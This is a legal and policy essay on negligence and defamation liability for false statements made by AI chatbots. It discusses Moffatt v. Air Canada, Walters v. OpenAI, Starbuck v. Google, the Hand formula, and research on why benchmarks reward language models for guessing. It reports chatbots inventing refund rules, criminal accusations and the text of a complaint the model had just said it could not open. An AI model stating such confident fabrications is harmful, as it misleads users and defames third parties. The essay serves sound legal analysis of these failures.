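The leading English case is *Hedley Byrne v. Heller*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1963. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, would have to pay for its client Easipower's advertisements if Easipower did not. It asked about Easipower's finances, and Easipower's bankers, Heller, replied that the company was good for its ordinary business, but that they gave this information "without responsibility". Easipower failed, and the agency lost more than £17,000. The Lords held that a person who gives information can owe a duty of care without a contract if they have in effect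 accepted responsibility for the information and the other person reasonably relies on them. The agency still lost the case because Heller had refused that responsibility in the same letter.

American courts often turn to section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law of civil wrongs by the American Law Institute. It covers people who, in the course of business, supply false information to guide others in their business transactions. They are liable for financial loss if they failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information and the claimant justifiably relied on it. The claimant must also belong to the limited group the information was meant to guide.

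The distinction between obtaining and communicating information is useful for AI, because a chatbot can fail to look up a fare rule, or find the right page and misreport it. The other limits in section 552 exclude much of what chatbots do. A student who gets a wrong date for an essay hasn't suffered a financial loss in a business transaction, even if the chatbot could easily have avoided the mistake.

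### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, though Moffatt, who had no lawyer, never called it that. Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. An employee said by telephone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could claim it after travelling. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, within the 90 days the chatbot had given. The following February, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had linked to the correct page.

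Rivers took five requirements from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada, and found that Moffatt had met them all:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a customer.
- The chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading.
- Air Canada made it negligently, having failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it, since customers should not have to check one part of a company's website against another.
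- The reliance caused a loss, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not produce them, so that defence failed too.

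Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for the two flights. At the reduced fare, with taxes and charges, they would have cost $979.48, so Rivers awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees made up the rest of the $812.02.

The decision gives little guidance on how much care would have been enough. Rivers inferred carelessness from the contradiction on the website and the airline's failure to explain it. An airline that could show regular testing would have presented a harder case. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Hedley, 2024), a message sent to other legal scholars five days after the ruling, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal that cannot bind the courts, so it is better evidence of how the elements fit a chatbot than of what a higher court would decide.

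### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights campaigner, sued OpenAI for defamation, which means damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. In defamation, the person harmed is usually not the person who read the falsehood. Negligence still matters, because in Georgia, where Walters sued, even a private person must show that the publisher was at least careless.

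The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) describes how Frederick Riehl, a journalist, used ChatGPT in 2023 while researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against the attorney general of Washington state. He pasted in parts of the complaint, which ChatGPT summarised accurately. When he then gave it a link to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link, but after repeated requests it stated that the lawsuit accused Walters, supposedly the foundation's treasurer, of embezzlement. None of this was true. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* reports Walters's claim that ChatGPT also supplied an entirely invented full text of the complaint, with the wrong case number. Riehl had the real complaint and established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

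Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* recounts two arguments OpenAI made early in the case. The first was that ChatGPT's outputs are "probabilistic" and so never really factual assertions, which would mean that no chatbot could ever state a falsehood. The second was that ChatGPT is a "private drafting tool" whose users are responsible for what it writes. The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds.

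She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had received replies from ChatGPT stating that it could not read the document and had no information past a certain date. OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT produced fabricated information.

Walters had also failed to prove fault. The test was what a reasonable publisher with the usual skill and experience would have done, and he offered no evidence of what that was or how OpenAI fell short. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut this. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it invented facts. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Cason's reply that this would make OpenAI liable for every error "no matter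 the care it took". Walters also failed to prove "actual malice", which he had to do because he was a public figure. Actual malice meant that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was.

The last ground concerned damages. Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him, and he could not claim punitive damages, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

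The accusation would probably still count as a negligent falsehood under the standard in *Truthful AI*. ChatGPT had just stated that it could not read the document, so the conversation already contained reason to doubt any description of the document's contents. Someone evaluating the statement would not need to know how much OpenAI had spent on reducing errors. Cason was judging the company's conduct as a whole, and a company can take reasonable care even though its product makes a false statement it should have been able to avoid.

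Goldman thinks the case was too weak to reveal much about when AI companies are liable, and he is right about the ruling on fault. Cason did not compare OpenAI's precautions with better ones, because Walters never proposed any. Goldman adds that reliance on industry practice favours OpenAI, which is large enough to set that practice.

### How much a warning excuses

Warnings helped OpenAI because they affected what a reader would take ChatGPT to be asserting and also counted as part of OpenAI's care. Walters objected that this made liability for defamation too easy to escape. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compared OpenAI to a "neighborhood gossip" who says "I don't know if this is true or not" before passing on a rumour.

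Later rulings suggest that courts won't always accept a general warning. In *Starbuck v. Google*, the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI products falsely described him as, among other things, a convicted criminal and an accused rapist. Google does not claim the statements were true. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, according to *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. Google argued that its disclaimers meant no reasonable person would rely on the outputs. Adams said she could not assess this without evidence of which warnings each reader saw. She said *Walters* was different because Cason had ruled on a full record, with evidence of what Riehl knew and did.

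Adams's decision applies a low standard, since a Delaware complaint needs only to allege conceivable facts at this stage. One of the alleged facts is a statement generated by Google's own AI that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a system he accused of constant fabrication. Adams replied that the figure could be true, which was enough for now. Starbuck will need better evidence at trial, because a system that fabricates criminal convictions can also fabricate user statistics. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses the "sensational" theory Starbuck hopes will prove actual malice, and asks what happens when a chatbot allegedly provides evidence against its maker.

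A court in Munich went further in May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two publishers to scams by confusing them with other companies. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court issued a temporary injunction and treated the summaries as Google's own statements, because none of the linked sources made the accusation. Google said that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court held that a statement is not normally excused because readers could disprove it through further research. According to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*, the court also said that the summaries would be useless if readers had to check them all.

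The Munich ruling may be overturned. Google has said it will appeal, and according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, a Berlin court decided in June, in a different context, that AI Overviews are just another form of search result. The Munich ruling is also not about negligence, since a German court can order someone to stop spreading a falsehood without finding them careless.

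Warnings may also become less effective as AI improves. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) expects people to believe AI systems more readily as they become more accurate and familiar, whatever the disclaimers say. A reader who has seen ChatGPT invent lawsuits might doubt an accusation that someone accustomed to reliable answers would believe.

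Under the truthfulness standard, a general disclaimer should count for very little. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" applies equally to a correct sum and an invented crime, so it doesn't help a reader tell them apart. A hedge on the particular claim would help, such as "I could not open the complaint, so this is a guess". ChatGPT told Riehl that it could not open the complaint, but then described it without saying that the description was a guess.

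### Whose care counts

Air Canada deployed its chatbot, OpenAI developed ChatGPT, and Google developed and deployed AI Overviews. In each case the court considered the company's conduct, because the software could not be held legally liable.

Ayres and Balkin compare AI programs to agents who act on behalf of people, except that the programs lack human-like intentions. If liability depends on intention, companies could therefore escape it by using AI. Ayres and Balkin recommend that courts either treat a program as if it intended the foreseeable results of its actions or hold the people behind it to an objective standard, such as reasonable care. They argue that people who replace a human agent with an AI should not owe less care as a result. For example, a company that uses AI to manage clients' money should owe them the same high duty as a human adviser.

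Ayres and Balkin also argue that the usual reason for protecting careless speakers does not apply to AI programs. American law requires public figures who sue for defamation to prove actual malice, because people who feared being sued over honest mistakes might stay silent. An AI program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. They accept that listeners have an interest in receiving information, but note that this interest does not protect a human who defames someone with actual malice. Their argument is less persuasive for the companies, because a developer that fears lawsuits could make its system refuse questions about real people, and users would then lose true answers as well as false ones.

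Ayres and Balkin compare a language model that makes false accusations to a badly designed product. They reject the comparison with a careless journalist because journalists are expected to research a subject before they publish, and a language model does not work that way. Designers should choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test the system, and update it when problems emerge. They should also warn users about particular risks, but a warning does not excuse a careless design.

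A design test would have changed the argument in *Walters*. The test in *Cason* was what procedures a reasonable publisher would have followed. Walters could instead have tried to show that a practical change, such as having ChatGPT refuse to describe documents it could not open, would have prevented the accusation. He would still have lost for lack of damage.

Several companies may share responsibility for a product. Ayres and Balkin give the example of one company that trains a general model, another that adapts it and a third that offers it to the public. They would make each company's duty depend on its role. If an airline's chatbot misstates a refund rule because the airline supplied an old fare page, the airline is the obvious one to blame. If the airline supplied the right page but the model often fails to use such pages, the developer may be at fault, and so may the airline if it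 never tested for this problem.

In their view, users also have a duty to check an accusation before publishing it. This is compatible with *Moffatt*, where the customer asked a company about its own rules and didn't pass the answer on to anyone.

Notifying an AI company of a falsehood can make fault much easier to establish, because the company then knows about the falsehood and nobody has to ask what the model believed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) argues that a company could be liable even under the actual-malice rule if someone tells it that its software keeps repeating a specific falsehood and it does not act promptly.

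Some scholars want the law to take more account of the system itself. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to obey human laws, because agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite experiments in which autonomous agents pursued goals persistently and formed their own strategies. The paper lists factors that courts could use to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. Both proposals would let a court say more about what the system did, but a human or a company would still have to pay.

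Identifying the right human can be difficult. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a US appeals court had held that a person, not an AI tool, accesses a computer under the federal hacking law, though which person did so was a harder question.

### Where the analogy strains

**Harm.** A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody owes no damages, because negligence law compensates for losses. Under the truthfulness standard, a careless falsehood is a violation even if its only reader spots it at once, as Riehl did. In this respect the standard works more like a traffic rule, which lets police fine the driver whether or not there is a crash.

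There is also good reason to drop the damage requirement. Tedone notes that a claimant in England must show serious harm to reputation, which is difficult if a chatbot made the accusation to one person who did not believe it. Answers also vary from user to user, so it is hard to tell how many people saw a falsehood. If a chatbot gives a million people slightly wrong financial advice, the total loss could be large even if nobody loses enough to sue. However, the damage requirement keeps trivial complaints out of court. Without it, judges applying the truthfulness standard would have to exclude them in another way, for instance by tolerating a higher chance of error where little is at stake.

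We call a thermostat that shows the wrong temperature faulty rather than negligent because it cannot take more care. If a language model is more like the thermostat than the farmer, calling its statements negligent seems to be a mistake. Ayres and Balkin avoid this problem by applying the word only to people. *Truthful AI* applies it to statements, which is defensible as long as "negligent" means only that a competent system could have recognised the likely error. An inspector can likewise say that a thermostat should have been accurate to within a degree without implying that it could have tried harder.

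A chatbot can make a negligent statement even if its developer was not negligent. Suppose a developer cuts its chatbot's avoidable errors from a thousand a day to one, and no competitor has done nearly as well. The remaining error is still a negligent falsehood, though a court might well find that the developer took reasonable care. Conversely, a developer that tests nothing can be negligent even if its chatbot happens to be right. Anyone who wants to punish developers therefore has to decide separately how many negligent falsehoods, and of what kind, amount to negligence by the company.

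Courts compare a defendant with a reasonable person in the same role, but it is unclear who or what has the same role as a chatbot. A human expert would seldom invent a court case, but no human could answer questions on every subject in seconds, so comparing a chatbot with a human may be too strict. Comparing it only with other AI systems risks being too lenient, because they may all share a fault that a human would find inexcusable.

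The best reply is to compare an AI system with both people and other AI systems. Where an AI replaces a person, as in an airline's customer service, the human standard should be the minimum because, as Ayres and Balkin argue, nobody should owe less care by using a machine. Where AI systems can do more than people, such as comparing a claim with thousands of documents, the performance of other systems is evidence of what was feasible. Courts have also refused to let an industry's usual practice set the standard of care when the whole industry lags behind. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable after their tugs sailed into a storm without working radios, although tugs did not yet generally carry them. The same principle would answer Goldman's worry that OpenAI can define reasonable care by its own practice.

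### Strict liability

The main alternative to negligence is strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for harm however careful it was. A claimant would still have to prove that the statement was false and caused a loss, but not that anyone was careless. This would help people who cannot find out how a company built or tested its system. Walters would not have had to prove fault, but he would still have had his problems with meaning and damage.

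An invented example shows how the two rules affect a company's decisions. Without checks, an airline's chatbot makes errors that cost customers $100,000 a year. Checks costing $20,000 would prevent $90,000 of those losses, so a court would find the airline negligent for skipping them. In this example, every customer with a valid claim brings it.

| | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of checks** | $0 | $20,000 |
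| **Customers' losses before compensation** | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| **Airline's total cost under negligence** | $90,000 | $20,000 |
| **Airline's total cost under strict liability** | $100,000 | $30,000 |

The airline saves money by checking under either rule. The checks would still miss errors that cause $10,000 in harm. Customers bear that loss under negligence, and the airline bears it under strict liability. The choice of rule can therefore affect whether the airline runs the chatbot at all. If the chatbot saves $25,000 a year in wages and has no other benefit, it costs more than it is worth, since the checks and the remaining errors together cost $30,000. Under negligence, the airline would keep it anyway, because it would pay only the $20,000 for the checks.

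The case against strict liability is strongest for general-purpose chatbots, whose benefits go largely to their users. A developer that had to pay for every false statement about a person, but earned little from each true one, would have reason to block questions about people altogether. Companies could probably still operate language models under such a rule, though Cason feared they could not, since companies in other industries insure against losses they cannot prevent. But in an earlier post about liability for AI libel, The Volokh Conspiracy observes that OpenAI can pay for lawyers, insurance and occasional damages, while a new competitor might not be able to. It adds that this is a problem with all liability for defective designs, and that the law does not exempt makers of driverless cars to encourage innovation.

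A care standard gives developers credit for precautions. AEI (2025), a think tank's commentary on *Walters*, defends the ruling by arguing that it encourages companies to warn users repeatedly and work hard to reduce errors. The example above suggests that strict liability also encourages error reduction, since each error avoided saves the company money. But a company can issue warnings almost for free, so a rule that gives them much weight may produce more warnings than improvements.

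Strict liability determines who pays for a false statement, whereas the truthfulness standard separates the falsehoods a system should have avoided from those nobody could have caught. A legislature could adopt both, making companies compensate people for every loss while regulators pursue only the avoidable errors.

It could also combine them in a single rule. Ayres and Balkin cite a bill that Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in 2023 on the use of AI in finance. It would have made people strictly liable for certain violations of securities law unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. The defendant would have had to prove that it took those steps. Under such a rule, Air Canada would have lost because it offered no evidence of its precautions, but OpenAI could still have relied on its expert.

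## Deciding whether a falsehood was avoidable

A falsehood is avoidable if reasonable care would have prevented it. An AI system can take care by checking a source, hedging, or declining to answer. Since it can always decline, every falsehood is literally avoidable, and a judge who used only that test would be banning all falsehoods. The judge also has to decide whether the care needed to prevent the error was worth its drawbacks.

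### A procedure for one statement

A judge can work through a complaint in five steps. The steps marked "sourced" come from *Truthful AI*. Its method for judging a statement has no separate step for weighing the burden of taking care, so the steps marked "reconstructed" add one based on negligence law.

| Step | What the judge asks | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | What would listeners have taken the statement to mean, and how confident did it sound? | Sourced |
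| **Falsity** | How strong is the evidence, including evidence that emerged later, that the claim is false? | Sourced |
| **Information** | What did the system have, or could it easily have looked up, when it made the statement? | Sourced |
| **Prevention** | Would checking, hedging or abstaining have prevented the falsehood? | Reconstructed from the causation requirement in negligence |
| **Cost** | Would that care have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent? | Reconstructed from the Hand formula |

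Evans and colleagues suggest scoring an ambiguous statement by the accuracy of each reading, weighted by how likely listeners were to adopt it. Their example is "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest in volume. If nine in ten listeners would think of height, the statement scores 0.9 out of 1. When a reply makes several claims, the judge should assess each one separately, but in the context of the others.

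The judge must also distinguish confidence from probability. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who claims to have weighed all the evidence and found that God is exactly 72% likely to exist. This speaker is confident in the figure and gives the listener little reason to look further. Evans and colleagues would let a judge fault the claim whether the figure was too high or too low. A hedged guess of about 70% would be harder to fault.

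To decide whether a statement was false, the judge may use everything known by the time of the complaint. The result is often a probability. For instance, if a chatbot predicts rain on a particular day next year, the judge can compare the prediction with how often it rains in that place at that time of year.

In deciding whether a falsehood was avoidable, only the information available at the time counts, including whatever the system could easily have looked up. A system may also rely on a source that it has good reason to trust. Evans and colleagues would not excuse developers who supplied the misleading information themselves. They treat promises separately, and would probably call a chatbot's broken promise negligent unless something unexpected made it much harder to keep.

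Checking a source prevents a falsehood only if it contains the right answer, and hedging prevents one only if it weakens the particular claim enough to match the evidence. Abstaining nearly always works, so many cases will depend on how much would have been lost by not answering.

An experiment in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows how the steps fit together. The researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

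Each reply gave a date without qualification, which implied that the model knew it, and each was false. The model may never have had a reliable record of the date, but it did not need one to detect the problem, because answers that change from one attempt to the next are a sign of guessing. Researchers already use such inconsistencies to find errors. If the model had abstained, it would have avoided the falsehood and the user would have lost almost nothing, having asked for an answer only if the model knew it. All three dates were therefore negligent falsehoods, even if the model could not have given the right one.

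### The Hand formula

The Hand formula is a way to decide whether a precaution was worth taking. Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a US appeals court decision about a barge that sank in New York Harbor.

In January 1944, two men working with a tug adjusted the mooring lines of a row of six barges, which then broke loose. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose, so nobody noticed the leak. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

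Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take the precautions is liable if

B < P × L

The expected harm is P × L, the probability of a loss times its size. If there is a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss, the expected harm is $100, so the owner should take a precaution that would prevent the loss for less than $100.

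Hand put no figures into the formula. He noted that people were constantly moving barges around the busy wartime harbour and might well do it carelessly, but also that an attendant has to go ashore sometimes. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for his absence. The owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking.

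A precaution usually reduces a risk without removing it. For AI statements it is therefore better to compare the cost of care with the reduction in expected harm. If care reduces the chance of error from P₀ to P₁, it is due when

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Suppose an airline's chatbot can look up its answers for $0.002 each, and doing so cuts its chance of error from 8% to 1%. Whether it should look up an answer depends on how much harm an error would do.

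| Harm from an error | Expected harm without the lookup | Expected harm with it | Saving | Is the lookup due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.40 | $0.05 | $0.35 | Yes |
| $0.01 | $0.0008 | $0.0001 | $0.0007 | No |

The lookup saves more than it costs if a wrong answer does more than about 2.9 cents of harm. A wrong refund rule could easily do that much, but a wrong date in a film quiz might not. After the lookup, one answer in a hundred is still wrong. If a wrong answer does $5 of harm, a human reviewer who could catch all the remaining errors would cost $2 an answer and save only another five cents, so the airline would not have to hire one.

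The judge has to use the harm that an error of that kind was likely to cause, rather than what one customer lost. Comparing Moffatt's loss of $650.88 with the fifth of a cent that one lookup costs would understate the cost of prevention. Nobody knew in advance which question would go wrong, so Air Canada would have had to pay for a lookup on every fare question, and most of those lookups would have changed nothing. Using likely harm also means that the judge does not have to trace what happened after the statement. The need for such tracing was one reason Evans and colleagues rejected a rule against damaging falsehoods.

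Judges will rarely have such exact figures. They can get an error rate from tests and the price of a lookup from a bill, but they have no obvious way to measure the harm to a voter who believes a false claim about a candidate. Even so, they can often tell, without measuring either, that a lookup was cheap and that an error could do serious harm.

### When to abstain

Sometimes a system can't look up the answer and must choose between answering and abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for this choice, based on exams that deduct marks for wrong answers. The examiner announces a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

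If a system has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining if this is more than 0. Multiplying by 1 − t turns the condition into

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t

Both sides contain −pt, which cancels to leave p > t. The system should therefore answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A system that is 95% sure can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points from answering, so it should answer. One that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 3 points at 0.75 (the paper mistakenly gives 2). At a threshold of 0 there is no penalty, so a system should always guess.

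Suppose a chatbot cannot look up a refund rule, and giving a customer the right rule is worth $0.50 to them, while giving a wrong one costs $5. If p is the probability that the chatbot's answer is right, answering is worthwhile when p × $0.50 is more than (1 − p) × $5, which means p must be above about 91%. A chatbot that is right 92% of the time may answer. If a wrong answer costs $10, the threshold rises to about 95%, and the same chatbot should abstain or hedge.

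Kalai and colleagues designed their rule for tests, and applying it to complaints is harder. They want test questions to state the threshold because the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users. Without a stated threshold, developers would struggle to agree on one. A judge who picked a threshold after a complaint arrived would treat the developer unfairly. Regulators could avoid this by publishing thresholds in advance for broad kinds of question, such as drug doses or film dates.

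The rule also works only if a system's confidence is accurate. A chatbot that is 99% confident but right 60% of the time would answer when it should abstain. A judge deciding whether it should have answered should therefore consider how often answers of that kind are right, not how sure the chatbot claimed to be.

### Errors that training makes likely

A developer might argue that its system could not have avoided an error because language models are bound to make some. Kalai and colleagues support the claim that errors are inevitable for the first stage of training, but not for the finished product.

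That first stage, pretraining, fits a model to the patterns in a large body of text, and the result is called a base model. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-fitted base model should make certain kinds of error even if every sentence in the text is true. They do this by comparing writing with an easier task, which is to sort sentences into valid ones and errors. Any base model can also act as a sorter, by accepting each sentence to which it assigns more than a certain probability. If it cannot sort true birthdays from false ones, it will also write false ones. For a test in which half the sentences are valid and half are errors,

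writing error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V|/|E| is the number of valid responses divided by the number of wrong ones. This is small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The other correction, δ, measures poor calibration. It compares how often the model produces the sentences it would accept with how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because otherwise the model could get a better training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

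Sorting is hardest when the facts follow no pattern. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help you work out another person's. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthday facts occur only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof uses Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample leaves out. If many facts appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all.

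A model may also make errors because it is too simple for the task or because it repeats falsehoods from its training text. Or it may face a problem that no computer can solve in a reasonable time, such as breaking a strong cipher.

A system can avoid stating falsehoods even about facts it cannot learn. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions with correct answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods. Base models hallucinate because pretraining rewards them for matching the text, but developers can teach them to abstain in later training. An error can therefore be statistically likely after pretraining and still be avoidable. A developer who knows that a model is unreliable about obscure birthdays can make it more cautious about them.

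Kalai and colleagues think finished models still guess because of how developers test them. They examined ten popular tests, of which nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave only partial credit. On such tests, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits doubt. Access to a search engine does not remove this incentive, because guessing can still earn points when the search finds nothing. The researchers published a version of this argument in *Nature* in May 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

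Developers are still responsible for the errors that these tests explain, because they choose what to train their models for. Changing pretraining might be riskier. Santosh Vempala, one of the researchers, said in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction during pretraining could have undesirable side effects.

Commentators disagree about how far the argument excuses developers. Storchan (2026), in the French essay *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, reads it as an admission that hallucinations are inherent in language models' statistical design. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the research, accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable, but denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain.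 OpenAI is right about what the proof covers. Storchan makes a better point about the effort of checking. As AI systems take on longer tasks, they make more claims that somebody ought to check, and people cannot keep up. Checking one refund rule may take little work, but checking a report that contains a thousand facts may take a lot, unless the system can do it itself.

Another difficulty is how the theory defines an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact only by whether it belongs to the source of the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia left out. Kalai and colleagues avoid this in their 2025 paper by separating valid statements from errors and assuming that the training text contains only valid ones. They accept that real text contains falsehoods, and expect these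 to raise error rates. But their theory treats a biography with one false date the same as one with twenty, so a judge cannot use it to assess how serious a falsehood is.

The word "hallucination" may make a model's false statements seem less avoidable than they are. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares them to a student's guesses in an exam, since training rewards a model for lucky guesses and does not punish bad ones. The comparison makes them seem more avoidable, because a person can admit to guessing but cannot simply choose to stop hallucinating.

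### Choosing a yardstick

To decide whether a system could have avoided a falsehood, a judge has to compare the system with something. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the right answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Whether V3's error counts as avoidable depends on whether the judge compares V3 with models like R1.

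If the judge compares V3 only with itself, the error looks excusable because the model failed every time. Evans and colleagues reject this test, which would reward developers for deploying weak systems. A system's failures should therefore not excuse a falsehood, though its successes can be evidence that the falsehood was avoidable.

A human expert would find V3's mistake inexcusable. The human standard is a useful minimum for simple tasks like this, but it is too lenient where software can do much more than a person.

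The best system available is too strict a standard to use by itself. If only one system can answer a question, every other developer whose system gets it wrong would be in breach, even if the leading system is very expensive or its owner does not let others use it. Under the Hand formula, a judge can consider the best system without requiring everybody to match it. Its performance shows that a precaution exists, and the judge can then ask how burdensome that precaution would have been. Spelling out an eight-letter word takes very little effort, so V3's mistake was avoidable.

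Evans and colleagues suggest comparing a system with others designed for similar purposes, in as similar a situation as possible. In their example, an AI system that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all other sales systems would describe the hats much more accurately, or admit that they did not know. This comparison fails if few similar systems exist, or if they all have the same incentive to exaggerate. Judges could build their own sales system for comparison, but they would have to decide how much weight it should give to making sales, and doing this for many markets would be expensive.

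"Truthful AI" proposes a benchmark that judges could use in many markets. Judges would train a varied group of AI systems to score the accuracy of statements from 0 to 1, with limits on computing resources to keep the comparison fair. A statement would be negligent if both the judges and the benchmark scored it below a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the judges, who know all the facts, give a statement about refunds 0.05. If the benchmark gives it 0.2, a competent system could have recognised the error, so the statement was negligent. If the benchmark gives it 0.8, a competent system would have made the same mistake, so the statement was not negligent.

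However, judges may find it harder to score statements consistently than to say which of two is more accurate. Evans and colleagues also make an exception for probabilities. If the judges put the chance of a delay at 90% and the benchmark puts it at 60%, a chatbot that gives 70% is not negligent, because it is closer to the judges' estimate than the benchmark is.

For most complaints, the best default is to compare a system with current systems built for similar purposes, because this shows what was feasible without requiring every developer to have the leading model. Judges should use a benchmark instead when a whole industry has the same reason to mislead its customers.

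### Hindsight and rising standards

Hindsight bias makes people who know an outcome think it was more predictable than it was. It is a particular risk here because judges usually learn that a statement was false before they consider whether the system could have recognised this. They also see the errors people complain about, but few of the correct answers the system gave on equally good evidence.

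Judges need to consider only the information available at the time, but this is hard because people cannot forget what they have learned since. One safeguard would be to have one group establish whether the statement was false and another, without knowing the result, assess how likely the statement had looked at the time.

Judges can also compare the system with others, provided they use versions from the same period. A model trained a year after an airline changed its rules may know the new rule only because it was in the training text, so its correct answer would not show what a system could have recognised on the day of the change.

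Standards will rise as judges update their comparison systems. Evans and colleagues say that judges who use accuracy scores could also raise the threshold gradually, which would give them more precise control. Cheaper lookups would raise standards too. In the example above, a $0.002 lookup was not worth making to prevent a one-cent harm, because it reduced the expected harm by only $0.0007. If the lookup cost $0.0002, it would be worth making, and an error that was excusable before would be negligent.

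Judges should apply the standard in force when a system makes a statement, not when the developer released the system. A chatbot released in 2024 that still answers customers in 2026 should meet the 2026 standard. This burdens small companies that cannot afford a new model every year, but they may have cheaper options, such as letting the old chatbot look up facts or making it decline questions it often gets wrong.

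### Deliberate ignorance

If judges considered only the information a system had, a developer could protect itself by withholding information from the system. For example, an airline could disconnect its chatbot from the fare page and then argue that the chatbot had no access to the fare rules. Evans and colleagues would hold a developer or owner responsible for failing to give a system information that it should reasonably have had, and would treat that company as if it had deployed a system that "knowingly" stated the falsehood.

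Cost also affects what a company should reasonably supply. Suppose keeping the chatbot connected to the fare page costs $2,000 a year and the chatbot answers 100,000 fare questions a year, or two cents a question. If the connection cuts errors from 8% to 1% and each error does $5 of harm, it prevents 35 cents of expected harm per question, so the airline should pay for it. An airline that merely forgot to connect the page has also failed to take care, so the judge does not have to show that the airline wanted the chatbot to lack the information.

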